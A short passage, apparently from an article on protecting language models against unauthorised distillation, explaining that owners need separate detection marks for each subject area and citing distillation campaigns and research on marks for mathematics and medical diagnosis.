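An owner therefore needs a separate mark, with its own patterns, for each subject that an attacker is likely to target. The campaigns Anthropic described concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning. Sun and colleagues built marks for mathematics and medical diagnosis but tested distillation only for mathematics.
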